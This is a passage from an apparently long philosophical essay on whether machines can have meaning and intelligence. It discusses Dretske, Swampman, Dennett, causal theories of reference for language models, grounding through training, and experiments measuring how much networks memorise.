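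This also explains how content could affect behaviour. B's electrical and chemical properties are enough to move the bird's muscles, so its content plays no part in the mechanism, just as a coin's value plays no part in a vending machine's. But to explain why the bird has a brain in which B moves those muscles, we have to mention what B indicated while the bird was learning.

In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Beckermann objected to an earlier paper by Dretske, arguing that having a meaning is not one of a symbol's causal properties, even in people. Dretske could partly agree, since in the bird example B's meaning adds no force to its electrical activity. The meaning explains how the connection arose, which is less than many people expect when they say that a person acted because of a belief.

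### A robot bird with the lesson built in

Suppose an engineer builds a robot bird that already has B and the connection to turning away, so it avoids striped beetles from its first day. Dretske (1993) assumed in *Can Intelligence Be Artificial?* that a state can't govern behaviour in virtue of its content unless the system acquired that state by interacting with its environment. The robot's B fails this test because it makes the robot turn away only as a result of the engineer's knowledge that striped beetles are bitter, not the robot's own experience. Somebody assigned B its function, as with the doorbell.

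Dretske would say that what B indicates explains the connection in the robot only through the thoughts of the engineer, who chose B because it indicates striped beetles. The difference between the two birds is therefore that B was selected by the bitter taste in the living bird and by someone who knew about beetles in the robot.

A robot could pass the test if it learned. It might leave the factory with B connected to nothing, sample some beetles and use an automatic procedure to strengthen whatever connections helped it avoid bad results. B would then get its job in the way the living bird's B did. Dretske had once been more pessimistic. In a paper of 1985, which Dennett quotes, he wrote that even the most sophisticated computers lacked something essential to rational agents. But in a letter to Dennett he allowed that people could in principle make "an artifact that acquired original intentionality",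 though not one that had it when it was made. (Original intentionality is what the first section called original meaning.)

The engineer still decides what counts as a bad result for the learning robot, but the living bird didn't choose to dislike bitter tastes either, because that dislike came from evolution.

Paul McNamara replied to Dretske in the same issue of the journal, in *Comments on "Can Intelligence Be Artificial?"* (1993). He distinguished between a system acquiring a representational state and a state it already has becoming representational. A town can get a library by constructing a new building or by converting an old warehouse. Similarly, a machine might have B from the start, and B might become a representation only after the machine has begun to deal with the world. Dretske gave reasons for thinking that content depends on such dealings, but not that the state itself must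 come from them. McNamara suggested that engineers could load machines with states "destined" to acquire particular contents, which the engineers could predict.

The robot bird shows what such a machine would need. If it turns away from every striped beetle and nothing could ever change that, success plays no part in keeping B connected. But suppose the robot occasionally tastes a beetle and would drop the connection if the beetles were sweet. They are bitter, so the connection stays, now partly because of what B indicates in the robot's own surroundings. The robot's behaviour was already correct and does not change.

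McNamara presented the result as a more modest version of the classical AI dream of programming a mind directly. Programmers could write all of the machinery, but its states would get their content only once the machine was running. If he is right, Dretske's theory allows programmers to skip nearly all the learning that a person goes through.

### What teleosemantics implies about Swampman

Dretske's theory belongs to a family of theories called teleosemantics. According to *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (Richmond, 2025), the central claim of teleosemantics is that a certain sort of selection history makes something a representation. Dretske relied mainly on learning, while Ruth Millikan, another leading teleosemanticist, relied more on natural selection.

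These theories are attractive because they explain how a state can be wrong. Natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, even though it still obeys the laws of physics. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) imagined an exact copy of himself that appears by chance while he is having a heart attack. Both clutch their chests, and Lalor's heart is failing, but on these theories the copy's is not, because nothing in the copy's past determines what the organ is supposed to do.

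If this is right about hearts, a similar argument applies to thoughts. Lalor set it out as follows:

1. Nothing has content unless there is a standard by which it can be right or wrong.
2. Nothing in Swampman is subject to such a standard, because he has no history.
3. So Swampman has no content.

Davidson used Swampman to illustrate the importance of history. Critics use the same case against teleosemantics because they find it obvious that Swampman thinks. The philosopher Dan Ryder informally surveyed his colleagues and reports in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that this was their most important reason for rejecting the theory.

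Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau accept that Swampman has no content and deny that this is a problem. Papineau compared the theory with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition isn't water, even if we strongly feel that it is. Similarly, he thought we should learn what representation is from research, even when the findings conflict with our feelings about an imaginary case.

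Millikan's version of the reply is that a good scientific category groups things that are alike for a reason, so what we learn about some of them tends to hold for the rest. People and birds, for example, are alike partly because they share an evolutionary past. Swampman resembles people only by coincidence, so he does not belong to the category of things that represent, just as he does not belong to the human species.

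Dretske tried to make the conclusion feel more natural by imagining an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel assembled by chance, say by a whirlwind in a scrapyard. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nobody made the gauge to show the fuel level, so Dretske held that it doesn't represent that level. Many people find this less shocking than the claim about Swampman, perhaps because they already think a fuel gauge has only the meaning people give it. If so, the example won't persuade them about minds.

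Davidson thought Swampman would come to have thoughts after some time in the world. Millikan and Neander are stricter. They hold that learning has to start from basic perceptual abilities that evolution has given a function, and Swampman has none. According to Lalor, Neander would say that Swampman can only "replica-learn" and acquire replica-beliefs. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Nicholas Shea, whose theory of this kind is more recent, accepts only that a newly formed Swampman would not immediately have settled content.

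The comparison with water is fair, but chemists had to show that being H₂O explains how water behaves, and teleosemanticists likewise have to show that selection history explains something. Richmond thinks Swampman can help test this even if he has no representations. Researchers test whether a part of the brain contributes to a task by looking at what happens when it is damaged or disabled. If performance is unaffected, the part probably wasn't contributing. Richmond proposes testing explanations the same way, by taking an explanation that cognitive scientists give of a real person, imagining that person without the history, and checking whether the explanation still works.

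Many explanations of what Davidson can do apply equally to Swampman. Suppose we explain how Davidson finds his kitchen in the dark. We describe a map in his brain and how he uses it, and the same description explains how Swampman finds the kitchen. But Davidson's map fits the house because he learned his way around, whereas Swampman's fits by an enormous coincidence. History therefore explains how a mind came to suit its surroundings, but not how it solves a problem once it does.

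#### Content after a fraction of a second

Lalor wanted to keep the requirement that thinkers have a history and still allow that Swampman can think. He argued that evolution and learning are only two of the processes that can keep a state in place because of how it relates to the world. Such a process might also happen within a single act.

Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman when he appears. His hand starts to wave it away, as Davidson's would. At this first instant, the state that moves his hand isn't about the fly. But his eyes follow the fly, and the hand keeps moving only because the fly is still there. Feedback from his surroundings now sustains the state, and Lalor held that this is enough to make it about the fly. He compared Swampman to someone who gets on a bicycle for the first time and rides off without wobbling. We wouldn't deny that this person was riding just because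 they hadn't practised.

Swampman would pick up other contents one at a time. If he seemed to want to climb a beech tree, he could ask a passer-by where to find one, and the answer would connect him with beeches. He would never remember climbing trees in the 1970s. Lalor thought Swampman would have no content at all if something moved him from planet to planet so fast that he never finished looking at anything.

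This makes the theory much easier to believe, but it also makes history less important. Even in the first fraction of a second, Swampman's brain does everything a thinking brain does, and it is hard to say what he gains when the first signals come back. If a machine had the right inner structure, its states, including McNamara's preloaded ones, would also have content almost as soon as someone switched it on in suitable surroundings.

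#### A map that fits by luck

Ryder accepted the conclusion that Swampman's states can't be true or false, and tried to explain why it seems so implausible. He imagined a machine that makes a mould of any object you put into it and then produces a small plastic copy. If you put in a hat, you get a model of that hat. If the machine breaks down and spits out a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob isn't a model of Elvis, because Elvis had no part in making it. On Ryder's theory, the outer layer of the brain is a machine of this kind, which makes models of patterns in the world, such as the way the properties of water or of cats occur together.

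Swampman's brain contains the same structures, but the world had no part in making them. Ryder compared them to a rock that happens to have the same shape as Davidson's house. You could use the rock to find your way around the house, but it would be accurate only by luck. In the same way, we can explain why Swampman opens a door by saying that he expected to see his mother behind it. Ryder thought this was a convenient way of talking that works because the structures in Swampman's head match the world. We feel that Swampman thinks because such explanations work so well.

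Ryder also argued that Swampman has perceptions, beliefs and desires, because his states play the same roles in guiding what he does as an ordinary person's, but that these states don't have contents that could be true or false. A belief that can't be true or false is strange. The argument also depends on a particular theory of how the brain learns, which Ryder acknowledged might be wrong or might not cover ideas such as number and cause.

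#### Ordinary people's judgements about copies

If the dispute depends partly on intuitions, it matters whether people outside philosophy share them. Psychologists have asked about physical copies of people, though not about Swampman himself. *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether each of 80 traits, half of them about knowledge, would appear in a replica of a person's body, and whether it would be present in the afterlife. The experimenters predicted that people would think the knowledge traits less likely than the others to appear in the replica, but more likely to be present in the afterlife.

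Other psychologists ran eight studies and found that people expected a physical duplicate to keep more of the original's physical properties than mental ones. The researchers took this as evidence that people think of the mind as separate from the body. Someone who believes this may deny that the copy has a mind because it lacks a soul. The studies don't test whether people agree with Davidson's reason, which was that the copy lacks a past.

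### Meaning that comes from natural selection

According to the causal-history objection, people's thoughts have original meaning, whereas any meaning in a machine comes from its makers. Dennett argued that this contrast fails because human meaning also comes from a process of design. His first example was the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When the tester accepts a coin, it goes into a state we might describe as "US quarter here now". If a worthless disc puts it into that state, the state is a mistake.

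Someone then sends the device to Panama, where it also accepts the quarter-balboas issued between 1966 and 1984, because they had the same size, weight and metal as US quarters. If the owner of the local Pepsi franchise chose the device to accept these coins, the same inner state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and a US quarter counts as the worthless disc. Nothing inside the device has changed. If the device arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing in particular.

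Most philosophers accept this about a coin tester, whose meaning they regard as borrowed. Dennett thought the same was true of people. He asked the reader to imagine wanting to live until 2401. You build a robot to carry and protect a capsule in which you will hibernate for four centuries. The robot has to find energy, foresee dangers and bargain with other robots, some of which may be competing for the same supplies. Since you will be asleep, it must make its own plans, and it may pursue projects you would have hated. According to the view Dennett was attacking, the robot still doesn't really plan or decide anything, because any meaning its states have comes from you.

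But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things, including people, as survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. If a robot's thoughts are not real because it exists to protect its builder, then our thoughts are not real either. Dennett concluded that the meaning of our thoughts is derived too.

The two cases differ in that the robot's builder has thoughts and purposes, whereas genes and natural selection have none. So a defender of original meaning can say that human thoughts got their content from evolution without borrowing it from anyone else's thoughts, and that this is all "original" was supposed to mean. Dennett recognised the difference, but he thought natural selection could still favour a design for one reason and not another. It favoured hearts because they pumped blood, not because of the sound they made. If a process without thoughts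 can give states a meaning in this way, it would be odd if a process guided by thought could not.

Dennett also had two objections to Dretske's reliance on learning, both shared with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. One is about when learning ends. Suppose that while our bird was still learning, B sometimes switched on for harmless striped beetles. Either those were errors, or B meant "striped beetle" all along and was never wrong. To count them as errors, Dretske has to say when B's meaning became fixed, and any moment he picks is arbitrary.

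The other objection is about what animals know without learning. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. The behaviour has an obvious purpose, since the other chicks would compete with it for food. Dretske replied that he didn't believe in innate concepts or beliefs. Dennett answered that if trial and error within one life can give a state a function, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

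If Dennett is right about this, it is hard to accept evolution as a source of meaning but reject engineering, since engineers also try out designs and keep those that work. Dretske would exclude engineering because engineers have purposes of their own, but that exclusion now needs a better defence than the claim that real meaning has to be learned.

Dennett thought that when a frog snaps at a lead pellet, there may be no fact about whether the signal from its eye meant "fly" or only "small dark moving thing". He accepted that there is also sometimes no fact about exactly what people think. Many philosophers find this unbelievable, but if they reject it, they have to explain what fixes the meaning of human thoughts so exactly and why a machine couldn't have the same thing.

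### From no content to no intelligence

Even if the stricter defenders of teleosemantics are right that Swampman's internal states have no content, the causal-history objection still needs a step from lacking content to lacking intelligence. Imagine that Swampman and Davidson take the same mathematics exam in identical rooms. Because they are physical duplicates, Swampman would solve every problem that Davidson could. To deny that Swampman is intelligent, we would have to say that finding a difficult proof took intelligence when Davidson did it but not when Swampman did.

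Block calls the string-searching machine unintelligent because people worked out its answers beforehand. Nobody did this for Swampman, and his brain goes through the same steps as Davidson's, so by Block's standard he should count as intelligent.

A mathematician who learned where Swampman came from would also have no reason to reject his proof, because a proof's validity, unlike a banknote's, doesn't depend on who produced it.

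Kuczynski made a similar point by imagining a copy of Einstein's brain in a vat. The copy might have gaps where Einstein had thoughts about particular things, but it "is surely not stupid". If it can't have any thoughts with content, Kuczynski would conclude that intelligence isn't a matter of handling such thoughts. He found this conclusion strange, but less strange than classing the copy with a rock or a cactus.

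Ryder's theory suggests what intelligence might consist of in that case. He described an inner model of a kitchen sink, with parts that stand for the positions of the two taps, the water temperature and the flow rate. If you set the parts for temperature and flow to the values you want, the parts for the taps show you where to turn them. The model works because its parts vary together as the features of the sink do. It would work equally well in Swampman's head, whether or not it was about the sink.

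Someone who accepts the step can say that reasoning means getting from truths to other truths for good reasons. If Swampman's states can't be true, he isn't reasoning, even though other people can read his answers as a proof. This position is consistent, but it makes "intelligent" a word like "sunburned", which describes a thing partly by its past. A machine might then fail to count as intelligent even if it could do every intellectual task.

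A machine might also lack content only briefly. On Davidson's and Dretske's views, it could acquire content by learning, and on Lalor's account the first few moments of feedback could be enough. Millikan and Neander deny that Swampman could ever acquire content, because nothing ever selected his parts for what they do. That reason doesn't carry over easily to machines, since engineers choose a machine's parts for what they do. Dennett cites Millikan to support his claim that the coin tester gets a new function when someone in Panama selects it for the local coins.

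## Whether language models have the history that meaning requires

Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history. People wrote the text it learned from and mostly meant something by it, and training then shaped the model's weights step by step. If meaning requires a history, the question is whether this is the right kind.

A language model might have the history that meaning requires in either of two ways. It might inherit the reference of its words from the people who used them before, as you did with the names of people who died before you were born. Or training might give the model's inner states content of their own, as bitter beetles did for a state in Dretske's bird.

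### Inheriting a name

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a person through a chain of use. Somebody names a baby, and other people learn the name and pass it on to others. Someone late in the chain can refer to the person even if they know almost nothing about them or have only false beliefs about them.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) applied this idea to language models. Ostertag (2025) repeats their example of a man called Luke in a reply, *Language Models and Externalism*. Luke reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and later asserts it himself. The sentence is false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, and it is Luke's only information about Peano. Yet Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. The history of the word connects it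 to Peano, since nothing Luke knows could.

A language model is in much the same position as Luke. People who doubt that its words refer to anything often argue that it receives only strings of symbols, and that a word's form doesn't reveal what the word stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen answered that the strings have causal histories. Each use of "Peano" in the training text already traces back to the man, and if that history is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for the model.

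They left open whether a speaker also needs certain intentions. Kripke had written that a person who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, addressed this requirement while assuming that language models have no mental states, which makes it harder to meet. He rejected the reading on which Luke must explicitly intend to use "Peano" as the article did. He proposed instead that Luke must only lack an intention to use the name differently, such as a decision to call his dog Peano. A model without mental states meets this condition because it has no intentions. Koch concluded that the names a model uses refer, and that many of its general terms do too.

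Koch uses the same theory to answer a well-known thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, a superintelligent octopus learns English by eavesdropping on people on land, until it can use "coconut" just as they do. Bender and Koller held that it still wouldn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word with coconuts. Koch thinks this is the wrong test for reference, since Luke could refer to Peano without being able to pick him out of a crowd.

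#### Whether the chain needs intentions

Koch overlooked a possibility, according to Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. A speaker may have to intend to use a name as others do, but the intention can be implicit, like the intentions that guide us when we walk. Suppose we ask Luke whom he meant by "Peano", and he says that he had no intention of referring to anyone. We would start to doubt that he had been talking about Peano. But he would still pass Koch's test, since he had no contrary intention, so the test seems too weak. (Green's own example uses the name "Obama".)

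Ostertag also insists that Kripke's chain is made of intentions, and he argues that causes alone could not settle what a word refers to, even when people use it. "Water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, but all the water that anyone has ever named or drunk contained oxygen, so the word's history leads back to oxygen as surely as it does to H₂O. Similarly, Peano's head was present whenever somebody introduced him, but "Peano" isn't the name of his head. Ostertag considers letting experts settle what a word refers to, but chemists themselves use "water" for slightly different things in different experiments.

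This is a good argument against the view that reference is nothing but causal history. It is weaker against the case for language models, because people settled what "Peano" refers to long before anyone trained a model. A newcomer only has to pass on what others have settled, and the dispute is about whether doing so requires an intention. Ostertag accepts that nothing prevents models' words from referring if no intention is required, or if models can have the necessary intentions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues instead that literal meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have, and that deference to other speakers is no substitute. It also grants that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

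Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, first defend the view that language models, like photocopiers or printing presses, transmit content without creating any. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. But they identify a problem for this view, which is that models also introduce new names for new things. If a model constructs a curve that nobody has described before and calls it "Peano's staircase", no chain of earlier use leads to that curve, so if the name refers to it, the model didn't inherit the reference. They point out that beliefs, desires and intentions in the model would explain such cases. Someone who is sure that models have none must say either that the new name refers to nothing until a person starts using it, or that its reference has another source.

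#### Reference from the designers

That source might be the people who built the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that Koch misdescribes training. The training program uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as a researcher might count uses of "and" in philosophy books without regard to their arguments. So no chain of communication runs from Peano's acquaintances to the model. Its sentences can still be true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers to questions. A thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth in the same sense, though it has no intentions. A duplicate of the model made by accident, a "swamp-LLM", would not provide truths.

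The counting analogy isn't quite fair, because someone who counts the word "and" doesn't go on to use it, whereas training leads the model to produce "Peano" in the kinds of sentences people would use to talk about Peano. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's answers about how it works. As ChatGPT itself said, those answers reproduce published descriptions and don't come from introspection.

A bigger problem with this answer to the causal-history objection is that the designers' intentions would give a model's output only derived meaning. Critics who compare the output to a signpost already accept that signposts have meaning of this kind.

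#### Meaningful words without a mind

Green thinks there is a simpler way to show that a model's words are meaningful. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language, in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. A person can do this without understanding the words. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. If the dog is barking, he has said something true without knowing what he said. But if dust happens to settle on the floor in the shape of those letters, the shapes are not words, because grammar had no influence on how the dust fell.

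Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their standard meanings. This conclusion applies even to words such as "every" and "not", which Koch's argument about reference doesn't cover. Green's contrast with the dust implies a requirement about causal history, but the requirement is undemanding and models meet it.

More generally, the meaning of a word depends on a practice that exists before any particular speaker joins it. A system could therefore fail every condition for having thoughts and still produce meaningful sentences, just as a printed biography of Peano refers to Peano although the book has no thoughts. If so, it is a mistake to argue that a model's output is gibberish because the model has no mind, or that the model has thoughts because its output is meaningful.

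### Selection by training

To answer the causal-history objection, we have to look at the states inside the model. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests how these states might be connected with the history of words. People have long used words to refer to things, which has left traces in the relations between words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

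In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which first circulated in 2023, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that some of a model's inner states really are about the world. Their title adapts an older problem posed by Stevan Harnad, who asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer when each symbol leads only to more symbols. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but the difficulty is similar. Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from teleosemantics:

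1. The state carries information about something in the world, because of some causal connection with it.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it was useful for the system to have that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. Text carries information about the world because people living in it wrote the text. This connection is indirect, but so are many of ours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives the example of enriched uranium, which most people can think about although they have never been near any. Peano died in 1932, so almost everyone who can think about him today depends entirely on what others have said or written. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that a substantial difference remains, because a model trained on text depends on people for everything.

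The second condition is harder. Suppose a network has an inner state, P, that is active when the text is about Peano. At first P has no useful effect on the output. Then the training program calculates that a stronger connection from P to words such as "axioms" would have reduced the error, and strengthens it. P now influences the output partly because of what it indicated during training, just as B came to control the bird's movements because of what it indicated about beetles.

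But the error that the program reduced was in predicting words. P's function may be only to indicate that certain words are coming, in which case P isn't about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens, which might include describing the world accurately. If training selects states for that function, a state can be wrong about the world and not just about the next word.

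#### Tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière are most confident about the training that developers do after next-word prediction to make a model helpful, harmless and accurate. For example, suppose the training text contains many copies of Luke's article, so next-word prediction makes "Peano" a likely answer to the question of who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Human judges then compare pairs of answers for accuracy alone and prefer "Gödel" to "Peano".

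A training method called direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The probability of "Peano" might fall from 60% to 5%, while that of "Gödel" rises from 30% to 90%. Over thousands of such comparisons, training strengthens the inner states that help the model give accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on facts such as who proved a theorem, not on which words usually follow which. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the states strengthened this way have the function of carrying information about the world.

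Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about next-word prediction alone. They think it is most likely to be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games. A model that learns to predict legal moves will do better if one of its states tracks where the pieces are, so training may select a state for doing that. Experiments can test whether networks contain such states. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, adds that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow a state to acquire a temporary function while a model processes a prompt, without changing the weights. This resembles Lalor's claim that Swampman could acquire content within a single act.

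Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that language models have minds or understand language. A state can have content without either, and they think edge-detecting states in the early visual system do. They also suspect that a model's contents may be partly alien. P, for example, might track a combination of topics that was useful for prediction but matches no human concept.

#### Identical models with different pasts

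Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to any theory on which tuning determines whether a model's words refer to anything. Suppose a model is already so accurate after training on next-word prediction that tuning leaves every weight unchanged. Copies saved before and after tuning would be identical, yet on such a theory only the tuned copy's words might refer to anything. Developers copy models all the time, so Søgaard thinks the theory leads to absurd results.

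Anyone who accepts teleosemantics already accepts something similar about Davidson and Swampman. Ordinary copying is also less of a problem than it looks, because a copy of a tuned model owes its structure to the tuning, much as an animal owes its structure to selection among its ancestors. The untouched model is a harder case. McNamara would answer that the tuning did change something, since the weights are now in place partly because they passed a test of accuracy. This answer is consistent, but the change makes no difference to what either model will do.

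Søgaard himself thinks that some concepts, such as colours, depend on the model's internal organisation, while names depend more on chains of communication. On this view, the untuned copy's words refer to things too.

### The world, or what people believe about it

Suppose all the judges have read Luke's article and mistakenly believe it. They will prefer "Peano" to "Gödel", and the training program will make the false answer more probable by the same method that made the true one more probable before. This suggests that tuning selects states for agreeing with the judges, which produces accuracy only when the judges are right.

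*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), draws this kind of conclusion. It accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and focuses on the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that after training on next-word prediction, a model's inner states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people have expressed in text and ratings.

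The case of the mistaken judges supports this, but people also learn from teachers who mark their work. If a pupil's teachers all think that Peano proved the theorem, the pupil will get marks for saying so, and we would normally say that the pupil has a false belief about Peano, not a true belief about the teachers. Teleosemantics may not settle whether a model's state represents the facts or the judges' beliefs. Those beliefs usually match the facts, so a state that tracks one will usually track the other, and training may have selected it for both. There may be no fact about which one the state represents, as Dennett thought of the frog's signal.

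Even if the ICML paper is right, a tuned model has states with content. Those states would be about what people believe, which is something outside the model, and they would have acquired their content from training. The paper would give us reason to doubt that a model is an authority on the world, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing inside the model is about anything.

#### Borrowed contact with the world

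Cojocariu makes a more radical criticism. Teleosemantics owes its plausibility to animals such as frogs. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the presence of real flies affected which frogs survived. A language model never encounters what it describes. The judges have encountered some of it, but they give the training program only a score for a piece of text, so the model's connection to the world depends on theirs.

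To illustrate the difference, Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and "outside" means a lethal near-vacuum. The settlers soon use "heavy", "outside" and "fresh air" differently because their lives have changed. But the model keeps suggesting a step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

This shows that a model with fixed weights can be badly out of date, but not that its states are about nothing. Someone who slept through the journey might make the same suggestion on waking, and we would say they were mistaken about Mars. The sleeper would soon notice the mistake, while a model without sensors would need somebody to tell it. But being slow to learn that things have changed is different from never having had a thought about them.

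Cojocariu also argues that a match between a model's states and the world is not enough for meaning. An AI-generated picture of a cat may look just like a photograph, though no particular cat played a part in producing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree, which is why they require selection as well. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a cautious position between the two. It concludes that models trained only on text may represent the world by sharing its structure, provided that the shared structure plays the right role in the model, and it treats this as an empirical question.

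Unlike the others, Cojocariu holds that a thinker has to start with direct encounters. He thinks a child is already in touch with cats before learning the word "cat", and that words only coordinate with this earlier contact. Since he thinks text can't pass on a history of encounters, he needs to explain how people who never met Peano can think about him. He could perhaps reply that having met other people is enough. He may be right about how children learn. But he also says that no test conducted in language could distinguish a system with this contact from one that had merely mastered the language well enough. If so, the missing contact needn't show up in anything a model writes, including a proof or a business plan.

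### Training by acting and by automatic checks

The charge of borrowing depends on people mediating between the model and the facts, but developers can sometimes train a model without relying on people to judge its answers. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by the permitted rules. If the training score comes from the checker, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proof. The same is true of a programming exercise in which a second program runs the model's code and compares the results with the right answers.

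Inner states survive this training because they helped the model find proofs that work or code that runs. The ICML paper's claim that tuning directs states towards human beliefs doesn't fit this case well, because the checker would reject a proof with an invalid step even if every mathematician believed the proof was correct.

However, automatic checks provide contact with only a narrow range of subjects. Mathematicians call a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers "Peano arithmetic", and a checker can help to select states that track what follows from those axioms. It can't help to select P for tracking Peano himself, if that is what P is supposed to be about. Similarly, a checker can confirm that arithmetic is incomplete but not who first proved it. Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. If the tests for a sorting program use only short lists, training may favour a method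 that fails on long ones, and it is then unclear what the states behind that method were selected to indicate.

Robots provide contact with ordinary objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière think attaching a language model to a robot helps little if the model only translates instructions into commands and another system moves the limbs. A camera isn't enough by itself either, because the model might learn only about patterns of pixels. Training that covers seeing, acting and succeeding together matters more. They cite Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training data combine images, language, the robot's body positions and sequences of actions. At least some inner states in these systems persist because they help the robot act successfully.

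Suppose one such state indicates that a cup is close to the edge of a table. Training strengthens the state's influence because moving more slowly when it was active kept the cup from falling. This case is very close to Dretske's learning robot. But if the training data are recordings of people steering the robot, training may be rewarding imitation, in which case the state's influence again depends on the cup through those people's skill.

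In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak objected that people still decide what counts as success, as they do when they adjust a simple industrial controller. People do choose the standard, but once they have, whether the cup falls or the proof passes doesn't depend on their judgment.

Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics applies to creatures whose mistakes risk death, so he could still reply that it does not apply to a robot, which loses nothing when it fails to grasp an object. But hunger matters in the theory because it affects which frogs survive, and so which states persist. Training also affects which states persist. If the danger to the creature matters in some further way, Cojocariu is also requiring a thinker to have needs of its own, which is not a requirement about history alone.

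Many current systems combine a language model with a memory, search tools and programs it can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content would belong to the model, the planning component or the whole loop. Different parts may have acquired their functions in different ways, so it may be impossible to give a single answer for the whole system.

### Competence without being directed at the world

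*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that a system needs representations about the world to be competent concerning it, at least where the competence is understanding. The paper can therefore hold that a language model represents only statistics and human beliefs and still allow that it may understand a subject.

One of Cojocariu's own comparisons makes this easier to accept. He likens a language model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who has never visited the country. If the copying was careful, you can find your way with such a map. It might even be better than a traveller's map, because it can combine what many travellers found. Whether the mapmaker ever saw the country affects how we explain the map's accuracy, but not whether you can navigate with it.

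Training also explains a model's competence, whereas Swampman's brain fits the world only by luck. People described the world, training adjusted the model to their descriptions and ratings, and the model's answers are often right as a result. If the causal-history objection is meant to exclude success by coincidence, it doesn't exclude language models.

If intelligence requires states about the world itself, acquired through the system's own dealings with it, then a model trained only on text and human ratings may not be intelligent, however well it performs. But engineers can try to supply the missing history by letting a machine act and learn from the results. The objection would then apply to one way of training machines and would not show that machines trained in other ways must lack intelligence.

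## Experiments on whether trained networks store answers or compute them

Block argued that whether a reply is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it, and that a reply it merely looks up is not intelligent. His machine was imaginary, but researchers can read every weight in a real network and change the numbers inside it while it runs. This lets them investigate how much of its performance comes from memorisation (reproducing stored examples) and how much from generalisation (handling cases that were not among those examples).

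Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of networks, uses basketball players to explain the difference between storing answers and computing them. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so a network can only memorise facts like these. Many tasks require both. You can form most English plurals by adding "s", but you have to memorise "children".

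The team also points out that, for any fixed list of inputs, you can describe any network as a set of lookup tables added together, by writing down what each part outputs for each input. Because this works for every network, calling a network a lookup table in this sense is uninformative. It is more useful to ask whether parts of the network respond to general features, such as a vertical edge in a picture, that also help with inputs outside the list.

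### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much networks store by training them on sequences that they could only memorise. The researchers picked each sequence's 64 tokens at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information (2,048 is 2¹¹), and no sequence helps to predict another.

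After training, the researchers measured how much better than chance each network predicted its sequences. If a network gives the right token a probability of one half, specifying the token takes only one more bit, so the network has stored the other 10 of the token's 11 bits. The researchers trained networks on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total number of bits stored levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight for networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights.

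Other measurements are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got only 0.785 bits with small networks and random answers. Even 3.6 may underestimate what a network can store, because training doesn't always find the most efficient way to store something. But it is the highest of these figures, so it is the most favourable to the memorisation explanation.

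At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. Developers have trained models on 15 trillion tokens of text. At roughly four letters per token and Shieber's figure of one bit per letter, that text contains about 60 trillion bits, so the model could store about 6% of it.

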